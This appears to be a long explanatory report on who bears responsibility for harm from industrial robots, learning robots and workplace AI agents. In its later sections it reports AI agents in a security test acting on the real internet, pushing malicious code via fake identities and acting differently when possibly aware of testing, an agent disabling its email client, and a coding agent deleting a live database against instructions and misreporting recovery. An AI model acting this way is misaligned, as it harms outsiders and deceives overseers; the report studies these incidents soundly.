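| Finding a fault with the power on | Provide diagnostics that work from outside the cell | Provide windows and a safe test mode | Decide in advance which steps need full lockout |

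Injury records are seldom detailed enough to show which of these measures was missing. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, including entering dangerous places and operating a robot while someone else was exposed to danger. They recommend that risk assessments consider operators' psychological and personal characteristics, because none of the three Korean assessments they examined did so.

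This advice is useful because boredom and haste are foreseeable. But calling an accident "unsafe behaviour" can hide a design problem, as it did at the Michigan die-casting plant. Two of the three Korean workplaces had no barrier between the robot and an operator less than two metres away. One assessment found that 20 of 27 hazards needed immediate action. The researchers' example of such action is protective equipment, which comes last in the order of risk reduction.

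None of these studies reports who integrated the cell, whether the risk assessment covered the task, or what instructions the handbook gave for it, so they can't be used to calculate what share of injuries the maker, the integrator or the employer could have prevented. The concentration of injuries in fault-clearing and maintenance points mainly to the integrator and the employer, but that is an inference from the tasks. Dei Svaldi and Charpentier reach a compatible conclusion in *Une étude des accidents en automatisme*, a French study of accidents with automated systems. They call for better analysis of the risks of operating equipment, better guards, and adequate information for staff.

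### Did the standards reduce harm?

Layne counted seven deaths in 1992–1997, then nine, nine, seven and nine in the following five-year periods. Deaths did not visibly drop after the 1999 or 2012 edition of R15.06. A sudden drop was unlikely because new editions mainly affect new cells, and old cells can run for many years.

But the number of robots also grew. CDC put the American total at about 6,200 in 1982, and Orr & Reno cite a 2021 industry estimate of more than 310,000. Deaths stayed roughly constant despite this growth, which suggests that each robot became less dangerous.

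The calculation below shows how far this argument can go. It uses Layne's death counts, but the numbers of robots and hours are invented. A robot-year is one robot operating for one year.

| | 1992–2004 | 2005–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 19 | 22 |
| Average number of robots (invented) | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Robot-years over 13 years | 1.3 million | 2.6 million |
| Deaths per 100,000 robot-years | 1.46 | 0.85 |
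| Hours people spend within reach of each robot per year (invented) | 100 | 50 |
| Total hours within reach | 130 million | 130 million |
| Deaths per 10 million hours within reach | 1.46 | 1.69 |

If the number of robots doubled, the death rate per robot fell by 42 per cent. There were so few deaths that chance strongly affects this estimate, and its approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 69 per cent to a rise of 7 per cent. If the number of robots more than doubled, a real fall is more likely.

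The last three rows show a bigger problem. If robots also became more reliable, so that people spent half as much time within reach of each one, then the danger per hour within reach did not fall, and better reliability could explain the whole drop in deaths per robot. This is plausible because robots of the early 1980s often broke down. Standards might still have helped, for example by encouraging layouts that keep people out, but the death counts cannot separate that effect from the effect of better engineering.

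Errors in the counts could also hide part of an improvement. If short descriptions caused the search to miss ten deaths in the earlier period and none in the later one, the rate per robot would have fallen by 62 per cent instead of 42.

Evidence of a decline is stronger in Ohio, where robot-related claims fell by 51 per cent between 2001 and 2020, and claims for injuries that kept people off work for at least eight days fell by 61 per cent. Suresh and colleagues write that safety standards "may have played a role".

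The Ohio figures are good evidence that claims became rarer among the insured employers, but much weaker evidence that the standards were the reason. Manufacturing claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but many factories closed temporarily in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ohio also had fewer manufacturing jobs by then, and workplace injuries of all kinds had become less common in the United States. The researchers could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers, and the data leave out most very large employers, which insure themselves.

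Robots can take over heavy or dangerous jobs, and Suresh and colleagues cite German research that links robots to a 5 per cent decline in disability. That benefit could exist even if the standards had no effect, so it does not show that the standards work.

To test the standards, researchers would need to compare similar cells built under different editions. They would also need to know whether each cell complied, how many hours people spent inside it, and how often someone narrowly escaped injury. The injury databases record none of this. Some official statistics don't separate robots from other machines. Uni Kassel's *Robotik und KI* gives German averages of 276 ordinary and 7 severe accidents a year for 2005 to 2012, but those figures combine industrial robots with automatic machines and transfer lines.

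Better coding of injuries would help, and NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* calls for a standard way to classify those related to robots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Injuries, Illnesses, and Fatalities* (2020) announced new categories for the worker's activity and location in the revised US injury codes. It gave drones and self-driving vehicles as examples of new technology but did not mention industrial robots. The revised codes apply from the 2023 data onwards, which makes comparison with earlier years difficult, according to the National Safety Council's *Non-roadway Incidents*.

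Layne's data end in 2017, and the number of robots worldwide has more than doubled since about 2018, according to The Robot Report. Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number. The number would identify the maker, but investigators would also need the integrator's name, the edition of the standard that applied to the cell, and the task the worker was doing.

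## What changes when robots leave the fence or learn?

The usual division of duties suits a robot that stays behind a fence and repeats a tested program. Newer robots that work within reach of people add most to the integrator's work, and those that drive around the building add most to the employer's. When a robot runs on software that learned its movements from data, it is harder to tell who is acting as integrator.

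### Working within reach of the robot

In a collaborative application, people and a running robot share a workspace. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), a technical specification known as ISO/TS 15066, explains how to make this safe. In 2025 ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into Part 2 of ISO 10218.

The specification covers four methods. In the first, the robot stands still under power while someone is close. In the second, a worker guides the arm by hand. In the third, sensors slow or stop the robot as a person approaches, which requires a distance calculation like the one for a light curtain but adds the robot's own movement towards the person. In the fourth, called power and force limiting, the robot keeps moving, but gently enough that any collision stays below set limits of force and pressure. This last method can replace fences and light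 curtains altogether.

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the limits that ISO adopted in 2016. These are some of them:

| Part of the body | Force limit when clamped | Pressure limit when clamped | Limits for a brief bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 newtons | 110 N/cm² | No higher limit |
| Chest | 140 newtons | 120–170 N/cm² | Double |
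| Hands and fingers | 140 newtons | 190–300 N/cm² | Double |
| Thighs and knees | 220 newtons | 220–250 N/cm² | Double |

A force of 140 newtons is about the weight of a 14-kilogram load. The robot has to meet both the force and pressure limits because they address different dangers. A sharp edge can exceed the pressure limit with little force, while a padded arm can put little pressure on the skin and still injure deeper tissue or knock someone over. DGUV says the layout should generally rule out any contact with the head, even when workers misuse the robot in a foreseeable way.

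The pressure limits come from tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 100 volunteers until the pressure became painful. The limits are the third quartile of the results. About three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below them, so contact within the limits can hurt. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries.

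The doubling of contact limits for brief bumps was an estimate from older literature. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes later impact tests that let researchers check it, and reports that the standards committees have the results. ISO expected the values to change. DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards body, lists June 2025 as the start of work on a successor. In the 2025 edition of Part 2, the contact limits are in an informative annex and are therefore advisory, but the annex on separation distances is binding.

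No single safe speed goes with these limits, because a heavier object hits harder at the same speed. A simplified calculation treats the worker's body as a spring:

maximum speed = force limit ÷ √(combined mass × stiffness of the body)

The combined mass is the product of the two colliding masses divided by their sum. Suppose the moving part of the arm acts like a 10-kilogram mass and the worker's upper body like a 40-kilogram mass. Both masses are invented. The chest stiffness, 25,000 newtons per metre, is the value DGUV gives for test equipment. The limit for a brief bump to the chest is 280 newtons.

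Combined mass: (10 × 40) ÷ (10 + 40) = 8 kg

Maximum speed: 280 ÷ √(8 × 25,000) = 0.63 metres per second

If the arm picks up a 10-kilogram workpiece, the combined mass rises to 13.3 kilograms and the maximum speed falls to 0.48 metres per second. A speed limit based on tests of only the empty arm would be about 30 per cent too high.

### Testing the application instead of the arm

BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, avoids the term "collaborative robot" and explains that only an application can be validated as collaborative. Nelson Shea made the same point in a 2016 talk, reported in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, by asking whether a weak, force-limited robot would be acceptable if it was handling a knife. A summary on StandICT.eu of the American report on test methods warns buyers not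 to consider a force-limited robot safe "out of the box".

Because the force of a collision depends on what the arm carries, the integrator has to take the measurements. In the procedure DGUV describes, the integrator uses the risk assessment to choose likely contacts, such as a worker reaching in to catch a falling part or leaning over to watch. The robot then runs into a fixed measuring device that stands in for the body. The device contains a spring as stiff as the relevant body part and records force and pressure at least 1,000 times a second.

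If either value is too high, the integrator normally lowers the robot's force and speed limits first. If the pressure is still too high, the integrator has to change the design, for example with padding, larger contact surfaces or a flexible gripper. DGUV considers large, heavy or angular workpieces unsuitable for this method.

Only limits that are safety functions count in the test, because an ordinary program setting can fail or be edited without triggering a stop. If such a setting keeps the arm slow, the integrator must switch it off for the measurement or assume the highest possible speed.

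The maker still has to supply reliable functions for limiting force, speed and position. The employer has more to do too, because a fence protects people whatever program the robot runs, while these measurements cover only the movements and parts that the integrator tested. A new program could send the gripper past a worker's face. DGUV recommends inspecting the robot yearly and measuring again after the program or tooling changes. It also warns that worn joints and brakes can change the forces.

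### Robots that drive themselves

A robot that drives around a warehouse has no fixed cell for an integrator to test. It may encounter forklifts, spilled liquid and people who were not there the day before, and it may also have a robotic arm.

The American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, has separate parts for makers, integrators and employers. Part 1, for makers, came out in 2020. According to ANSI, it requires the maker to document a "specified operating environment" in which the robot's risk is acceptable. Part 2, for integrators, followed in 2023 and covers integrating, configuring and customising a robot or a fleet for a particular site (RoboticsTomorrow, *ANSI/A3 R15.08-2 Safety Standard for Industrial Mobile Robot Systems and Applications*, 2023). Part 3, for employers, came out on 23 April 2026. According to A3 (2026), it covers risk assessment and the management of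 changes to the robot application and the "current operating environment".

The employer's main task is to keep the site within the conditions the maker specified. Suppose the maker specifies level floors and aisles at least two metres wide. If a supervisor narrows an aisle to 1.5 metres by storing pallets in it, the robot is no longer working in the conditions it was designed for, even though nobody has altered the robot. The integrator makes most decisions about floor space once for a fixed robot, but warehouse staff may make them several times a day for a mobile one.

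As a rough measure of the difference, the employer's part of R15.08 has 77 pages, compared with about 29 in the fixed-robot standard. R15.08 is also mainly for workplaces where the people around the robots have been trained, so the employer has to work out how to deal with untrained visitors, such as lorry drivers.

Like the Americans, ISO is starting with the makers of industrial mobile robots. It has a working draft for them and plans a separate part on integration.

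### A death and two injuries in Washington State

In 2015, a driverless, laser-guided forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator in a water-bottling company's warehouse. A Washington state programme that works with NIOSH investigated the death. An alarm had shown that the forklift had detected an obstacle and stopped. According to NIOSH, the man probably tried to pull away a piece of plastic that had caught on the raised forks. He was under the forks, outside the area the sensors covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed work and the forks came down on him.

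The manufacturer's instructions required an emergency stop before anyone removed an obstacle. The investigators' published recommendations were all for employers, who should put the manufacturer's requirements into written procedures, train workers on the specific hazards, and check that workers follow the rules.

That advice is sound, but it relies on the weakest step in the order of risk reduction. The forklift restarted automatically when its sensors detected no obstacle, but they could not detect anything under the forks. A button that someone had to press before the forklift moved again would have protected a worker who forgot the emergency stop. Only the maker, or an integrator with access to the controls, could have added that button. OSHA's guide describes a similar accident in a fixed cell, where a robot resumed its path after a worker cleaned a sensor.

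The programme also investigated two injuries from demolition robots, which are remote-controlled machines for breaking up concrete. One operator wore the controller at his waist. When he went to move the power cable, the controller bumped against the machine, which then moved and pinned him against a wall. The other operator stood in a narrow space between the machine and the side of an excavation. As he pressed the breaker harder into the concrete, a stabilising leg lifted, and the machine shifted and crushed his foot.

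These machines raise the same difficulty as mobile robots, although they did not choose their own movements. Every demolition job has a new layout, and no integrator designs it. The investigators recommended that employers analyse the hazards of each new job with the operators, keep people out of a defined risk zone and consider proximity alarms. In effect, the employer does part of an integrator's work at every site. Three cases cannot show how common such accidents are, and NIOSH notes that injury records contain little about newer robots.

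### Robots that learn their movements

A programmer sets a conventional robot's positions and the path between them. A learned controller is software trained on examples, such as human demonstrations or simulated attempts, to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Nobody writes the path, and a small change in lighting or in an object's position can alter it.

Such robots are still uncommon in factories, but their numbers are growing. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that companies shipped about 2,500 humanoid robots in 2024, and cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. It also points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time will make 100 mistakes a day.

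Most of those mistakes would be harmless, such as a dropped box, but showing that dangerous ones are rare enough takes a lot of testing. If a robot makes *n* movements without a dangerous error, then by a standard statistical rule we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in *n*. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes 3 million movements without a dangerous error. At 10,000 movements a day, that is 300 days, which is longer than any integrator has before handover. The result also applies only to the software and conditions tested, so an update could mean starting again.

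A developer with hundreds of robots in use can collect that evidence much faster. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit says robots have to learn from every failure and unexpected situation, and that humanoids are about ten years behind self-driving cars in the systems needed for this (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). iMerit sells AI training services, so it would gain from such an effort. But Cass is right that a polished demonstration under ideal conditions shows little about rare situations.

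A robot's behaviour can change in at least three ways after the integrator has tested it and handed it over. The developer can send an update to every robot at once, a worker can demonstrate a new task, or someone can tell the robot to do something else. A robot application includes its workpiece and program, so an operator who asks a robot to pack kitchen knives instead of towels has created a new application. No one has assessed its risks, and the operator probably doesn't realise that they have done an integrator's job.

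An employer could limit this by restricting the robot to a list of assessed tasks and objects, though it would lose some of the flexibility it paid for. It could also require the developer to announce updates in advance and say what they affect, so somebody can decide which tests to repeat.

### A separate system that sets the limits

The usual answer is to let the learned controller choose the movements and have a separate, conventional safety system limit them. The safety system has its own sensors and simple, thoroughly tested logic. If the learned controller commands two metres per second near a person and the limit is 0.5, the safety system slows or stops the robot, whatever the reason for the command. A 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission describes this arrangement, among others, but is not binding.

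The arrangement extends DGUV's rule that only safety functions count when measuring force-limited robots. The integrator assumes the learned controller may command the worst movement the safety system allows, and tests that movement. The result then stays valid when the learned controller is updated, provided the update cannot alter the safety system. Robots have an advantage here over agents that act only in software, whose harmful actions may have no measurable speed or force.

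A robot that slows down for the worst case will often do so when the movement was harmless. This lowers output, and the employer may be tempted to raise the limits. The safety system also has to detect people reliably. A laser scanner can do this without machine learning, but it cannot always tell a person from a pallet. If the company uses a camera system that relies on machine learning to make that distinction, part of the safety system is learned, and the EU's Machinery Regulation may require an outside assessment if the system keeps evolving.

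Stopping can also be dangerous. A conventional arm has brakes that hold it in place when the power goes off, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. If a 60-kilogram robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 470 joules, although only part of that would reach a person underneath. The force limit in the chest example above corresponds to a collision energy of about 1.6 joules, so the fall releases about 300 times as much.

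One solution is a controlled movement to a stable position. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, presumably because it then has less far to fall. But kneeling takes time and working motors, so the robot needs power and some form of balance control when a conventional safety system would cut both.

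A sudden stop can also cause trouble for a stable robot, such as one halfway through pouring a liquid. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that companies approve in advance how the robot will break off each action, then test this by withdrawing its permission at random moments and comparing what happens with the plan. The maker can test whether the robot kneels safely on a flat floor, but its safety when kneeling on a ramp, with a full tray and a worker beside it, depends on the site.

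Speed and force limits also do not prevent harm that comes from the object or the task. Rachman and colleagues open their article with a request to a care robot to run a "nice and toasty" bath. The robot could fill the bath with scalding water while moving slowly and touching nobody. A valve that caps the water temperature would prevent the burn however the robot interpreted the request, but somebody has to think of it and install it. The integrator can list such hazards for a robot with a single task, but the list has no obvious end for a robot that accepts any spoken request.

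### Standards for humanoids

The main international project for humanoids at work is ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance, whether they have legs or wheels, in workplaces closed to the public. By June 2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage, at which national bodies comment on the text. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes the draft as covering the robot itself, under intended use and foreseeable misuse. Like ISO 10218, the draft excludes the hazards of loads such as molten metal and acids. A second part is to cover integration.

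The draft standard may be published too late for the first large deployments. Novanta, a components supplier in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline (*How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*), which points to publication in mid-2028. Koetsier expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months of October 2026, or by about April 2028. Forecasts about robots are often too optimistic, but the part of the standard on integration will probably be published even later than this one.

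Other work fills only some of the gap. An IEEE study group has mapped what existing standards leave out, but The Robot Report stresses that the group's document does not set a standard. A revised ISO standard for service robots in personal and commercial use, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was in its final approval stage in June 2026 and is more likely to cover a robot in a care home. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, with less attention to standards and cybersecurity.

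China has moved faster. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, Beijing Daily reported in November 2026. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. Many of the other figures concern performance. A robot using one arm should grip a rigid object in at least 90 per cent of attempts, and a fragile or easily deformed object in at least 85 per cent. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the movement section, called the figures a minimum standard.

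These figures help buyers compare robots, but a robot that meets the 85 per cent target may still drop 15 glass bottles in every 100. Whether that matters depends on what is in the bottles and who is standing nearby, which an integrator's risk assessment has to consider. An employer that buys a humanoid before ISO finishes the integration part of its standard may have to assess those risks alone.

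## Who answers when an AI agent causes harm at work?

An AI agent can do serious harm without moving anything, for example by deleting a customer's records, paying a fraudulent invoice or leaking a personnel file. Nobody can sue or fine the agent, so courts and regulators have to find a responsible person or company. They usually start with the organisation that put the agent to work, but other companies made many of the choices that shaped what the agent did.

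### The chain behind an agent

Suppose a parts wholesaler uses an agent to read suppliers' emails, order stock and pay invoices. A developer trained the language model. The builder, a software company, gave it standing instructions, memory and the ability to operate other programs. Tool suppliers run the email service, the ordering platform and the bank's payment system. The wholesaler is the deployer, and the user is a purchasing clerk who gives the agent its daily tasks. One company can fill several of these roles.

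Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* how knowledge is divided along such a chain. Developers know their models' limits and known failures, but not how customers will use them. Builders are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. Deployers know their own business best, but may never hear about weaknesses found earlier in the chain.

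| Party | What it controls | What it often does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, built-in safeguards, model updates | Which accounts and tools the agent will have |
| Agent builder | Standing instructions, memory, default permissions | How each customer will set the agent up |
| Tool supplier | Access to its service, limits on automated actions | Whether a person or an agent is using the account |
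| Deployer | The agent's purpose, accounts, spending limits and supervision | Weaknesses in the model and the agent software |
| User | The request, and sometimes the final approval | Which steps the agent will take |

A supplier may keep a weakness secret for commercial reasons, or may not have noticed it. Some risks arise only when several parties' choices combine. The wholesaler's model might act too readily on text in emails, the builder might let the agent open attachments, and the bank might accept payments below £10,000 without a second approval. A fraudster who emails a false invoice for £9,500 needs all three conditions to get the money.

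The tool supplier is in an awkward position because the agent works inside someone else's account. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, point out that a platform may block agents to protect its fraud detection or simply its business. They propose requiring platforms to admit agents that meet a certified standard. The standard would include a record of what the agent did and a way for the user to withdraw permission. Without it, the builder would have too little reason to invest in safety, since part of the harm falls on the platform and its other customers.

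Even an agent's configuration can change without anyone deciding to change it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail. The model's developer shaped the agents through training, and each agent's owner shaped it through instruction files and permissions, but the agents could also rewrite those files. One agent that was supposed to keep something confidential had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client. The missing tool, the permission to disable the client and the model's poor judgement each came from a different part of the chain. The researchers had given the agents unusually free access, so the study shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

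### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates companies before harm occurs. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. The builder of the wholesaler's agent would normally be its provider. A company that trains a general-purpose model has separate duties, including giving documentation to the companies that build on it.

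The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore likely to be high-risk, while one that pays invoices usually is not, even if it could lose a lot of money.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and assess its compliance before putting it on the market. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. An employer must also tell affected workers before using such a system on them.

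None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, while machinery is handled separately. A private company's system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. For now, deployers have a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the amended text does not require them to guarantee any particular level.

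Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the wholesaler's personnel manager tells a general office agent to start ranking job applicants, the wholesaler may become a provider without changing any code.

Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then give the new one adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the wholesaler with all of a provider's duties but little of the information needed to meet them.

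Under another amended rule, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its model, tools and components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not. Breaking either rule can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies.

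### What the new Product Liability Directive leaves out

Compensation comes under a different law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

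The Directive also suits software because it keeps a manufacturer liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply a necessary security update. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. Suppliers cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person.

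But only people can claim under the Directive, not companies, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or data. It excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial losses. A warehouse worker run over by an agent-controlled forklift could claim against the software's manufacturer if the software was defective. A wholesaler whose agent pays a fraudster or wipes the customer database would have to rely instead on its contract or on national law.

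### American law, Singapore's guidance and the small print

In the United States, liability for harm caused by an AI agent depends largely on the state. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, explain why an agent's independence can protect its user and developer from liability. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool. Both can say they neither intended nor foresaw the copying.

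California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, removes part of that protection. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute that it was careless, that the harm was foreseeable, or that its conduct caused it, and can argue that others share the fault, so the court still has to decide which company pays.

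Colorado has gone further for claims under its antidiscrimination law. Its 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault for these claims between developers and deployers based on each one's share, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The rule could apply to an agent that rejects job applicants, but not to one that deletes files.

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and data from the outset, to decide which actions need a person's approval, to test and monitor the agent, and to train the people who use it. It is mostly advice to deployers, and although it says that people remain accountable for what their agents do, it does not give victims a new right to compensation.

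Between companies, the contract usually matters most. Business terms for AI services commonly don't promise correct output, exclude liability for lost profits and data, and cap other liability at about a year's fees. If the wholesaler pays $6,000 a year for its agent and the agent sends $80,000 to a fraudster, such a cap would leave the wholesaler at least $74,000 short, even if the builder was plainly at fault. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small one generally has to accept the standard terms.

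### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026, agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, took action against people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and acted on the real internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, of which 17 involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model and two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

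In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

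AISI acted as both builder and deployer. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which it was allowed to do as a trusted tester. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty task description wrongly implied that the challenge could not be solved within the rules. Nobody was watching the runs live, but general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July. AISI stopped every run within an hour.

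These facts seem to place most of the responsibility on AISI, but the agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the basic facts, including that internet access was on and the safeguards were off, and reports that nine of the 43 runs using Anthropic's model were affected.

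Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation for AISI. The model often wrote in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. This evidence suggests that the behaviour came from the developers' training, which AISI could not have corrected by changing its settings.

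AISI and Anthropic investigated separately, and AISI also planned a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. An outside review matters because AISI and Anthropic each had a reason to emphasise the other's part. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about why newer models behaved better. Either training had improved, or the models had recognised that they were in a test. If the models had recognised the test, a deployer could not rely on the improvement in ordinary work.

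Anthropic faced a similar problem with responsibility in four earlier tests, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. One outside partner had built all four tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 records missed a January break-in, which the company found only in August. A victim without access to those records would have had little chance of tracing the intrusion to the developer, the partner or anyone else.

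### A deleted company database

Ordinary commercial use has produced losses too. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using a coding agent from the software company Replit to build an application for his business community, SaaStr. By his account, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives, although he had repeatedly told it to make no further changes. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

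Lemkin had chosen to let the agent work on a system with real data. But in the product Replit had built, an instruction to change nothing was only text for the model to read and did not block the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. As the builder, Replit could make these changes once for every customer.

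Most of the public account comes from Lemkin and Masad, because no regulator had to investigate the loss of a business database as it might investigate a workplace death. Even if the data had been lost permanently, the new European directive would not have covered a victim like SaaStr.

### Where the blame goes when people blame the AI

Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when people who blame an AI system learn that it cannot legally be at fault. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four short cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI itself. They divided it again without the AI, and a third time after learning how the percentages would affect compensation.

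Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of them. One wrote that the AI deserved most of the blame for the data loss because it had deleted important files "without checking with anyone first". Participants who saw everyday AI systems as more humanlike were barely more likely to blame the AI.

Three people who judged the leaked manuscript identically at first show how differently they could reassign the AI's share.

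| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third moved blame from the deployer to the victim and the user. If the loss were $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share, the victim would receive $90,000 under the first juror's split and $75,000 under the third's.

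When the AI was removed from the list, some of its share went to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed it (73 per cent). This is partly because removing one party raises the others' percentages. Blame shifted to the victim or the user by more than a proportional increase in 26 of 95 judgments (27 per cent). The lower figure is the better measure of a real tendency to spare the deployer. Some of those shifts may still be ordinary inconsistency, because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI on the list. The participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another.

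Learning the financial consequences rarely moved anyone across a legal threshold, such as the point at which a victim receives nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making any company that carelessly deploys or uses generative AI liable for the victim's whole recoverable loss. In the third juror's case, the victim could then collect $75,000 from the deployer alone, instead of $30,000. That would help when the user has no money, but it would not restore the $15,000 the victim lost by being assigned a larger share of the fault.

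The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already warned that the nearest human may absorb the blame for an automated system's failure. She called that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator takes the blame and the technology and its owners are protected. In the wholesaler's office, it would be the clerk who clicked "approve" on the false invoice, perhaps the two-hundredth that day. The clerk may still lose the job even if the employer pays the damages. Reed and colleagues expect people to start approving an AI's suggestions without thinking, and hold the organisation responsible for countering that. The mock-juror results fit Elish's warning, although the users in the study may not have been employees with a manager and a daily quota.

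### Developer, deployer, or each according to control

One argument for making the developer liable is Calabresi's, that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The developer knows its model best and can correct a dangerous tendency once for every customer. It can also insure against losses and spread the cost, as Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued of manufacturers in 1944. The main objection is that the developer does not choose what the agent can access. If the developer paid for all the harm, a deployer would have less reason to set a low payment limit or keep an agent away from live data, and the developer might withdraw useful products from customers whose precautions it could not check.

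Placing liability on the deployer treats the agent much like an employee. A company is generally liable for its clerk's mistakes at work, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the same rule for agents would stop companies from escaping liability by replacing staff with software. Victims could also find the defendant easily, since they usually know whose agent they dealt with. However, Reed and colleagues consider agents less predictable than employees, and there are no reliable explanations of agents' actions. A small deployer may take every precaution it knows of and still be ruined by a fault in the model, because its contract lets it recover only a year's fees.

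Reed and colleagues prefer to divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated business primarily responsible. Microsoft, which sells AI models and agents, funded their research, but the proposal would increase suppliers' responsibility. Mukherjee and Chang suggest a court could collect the evidence by examining what goal the agent was pursuing, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, then tracing each to the people who chose it.

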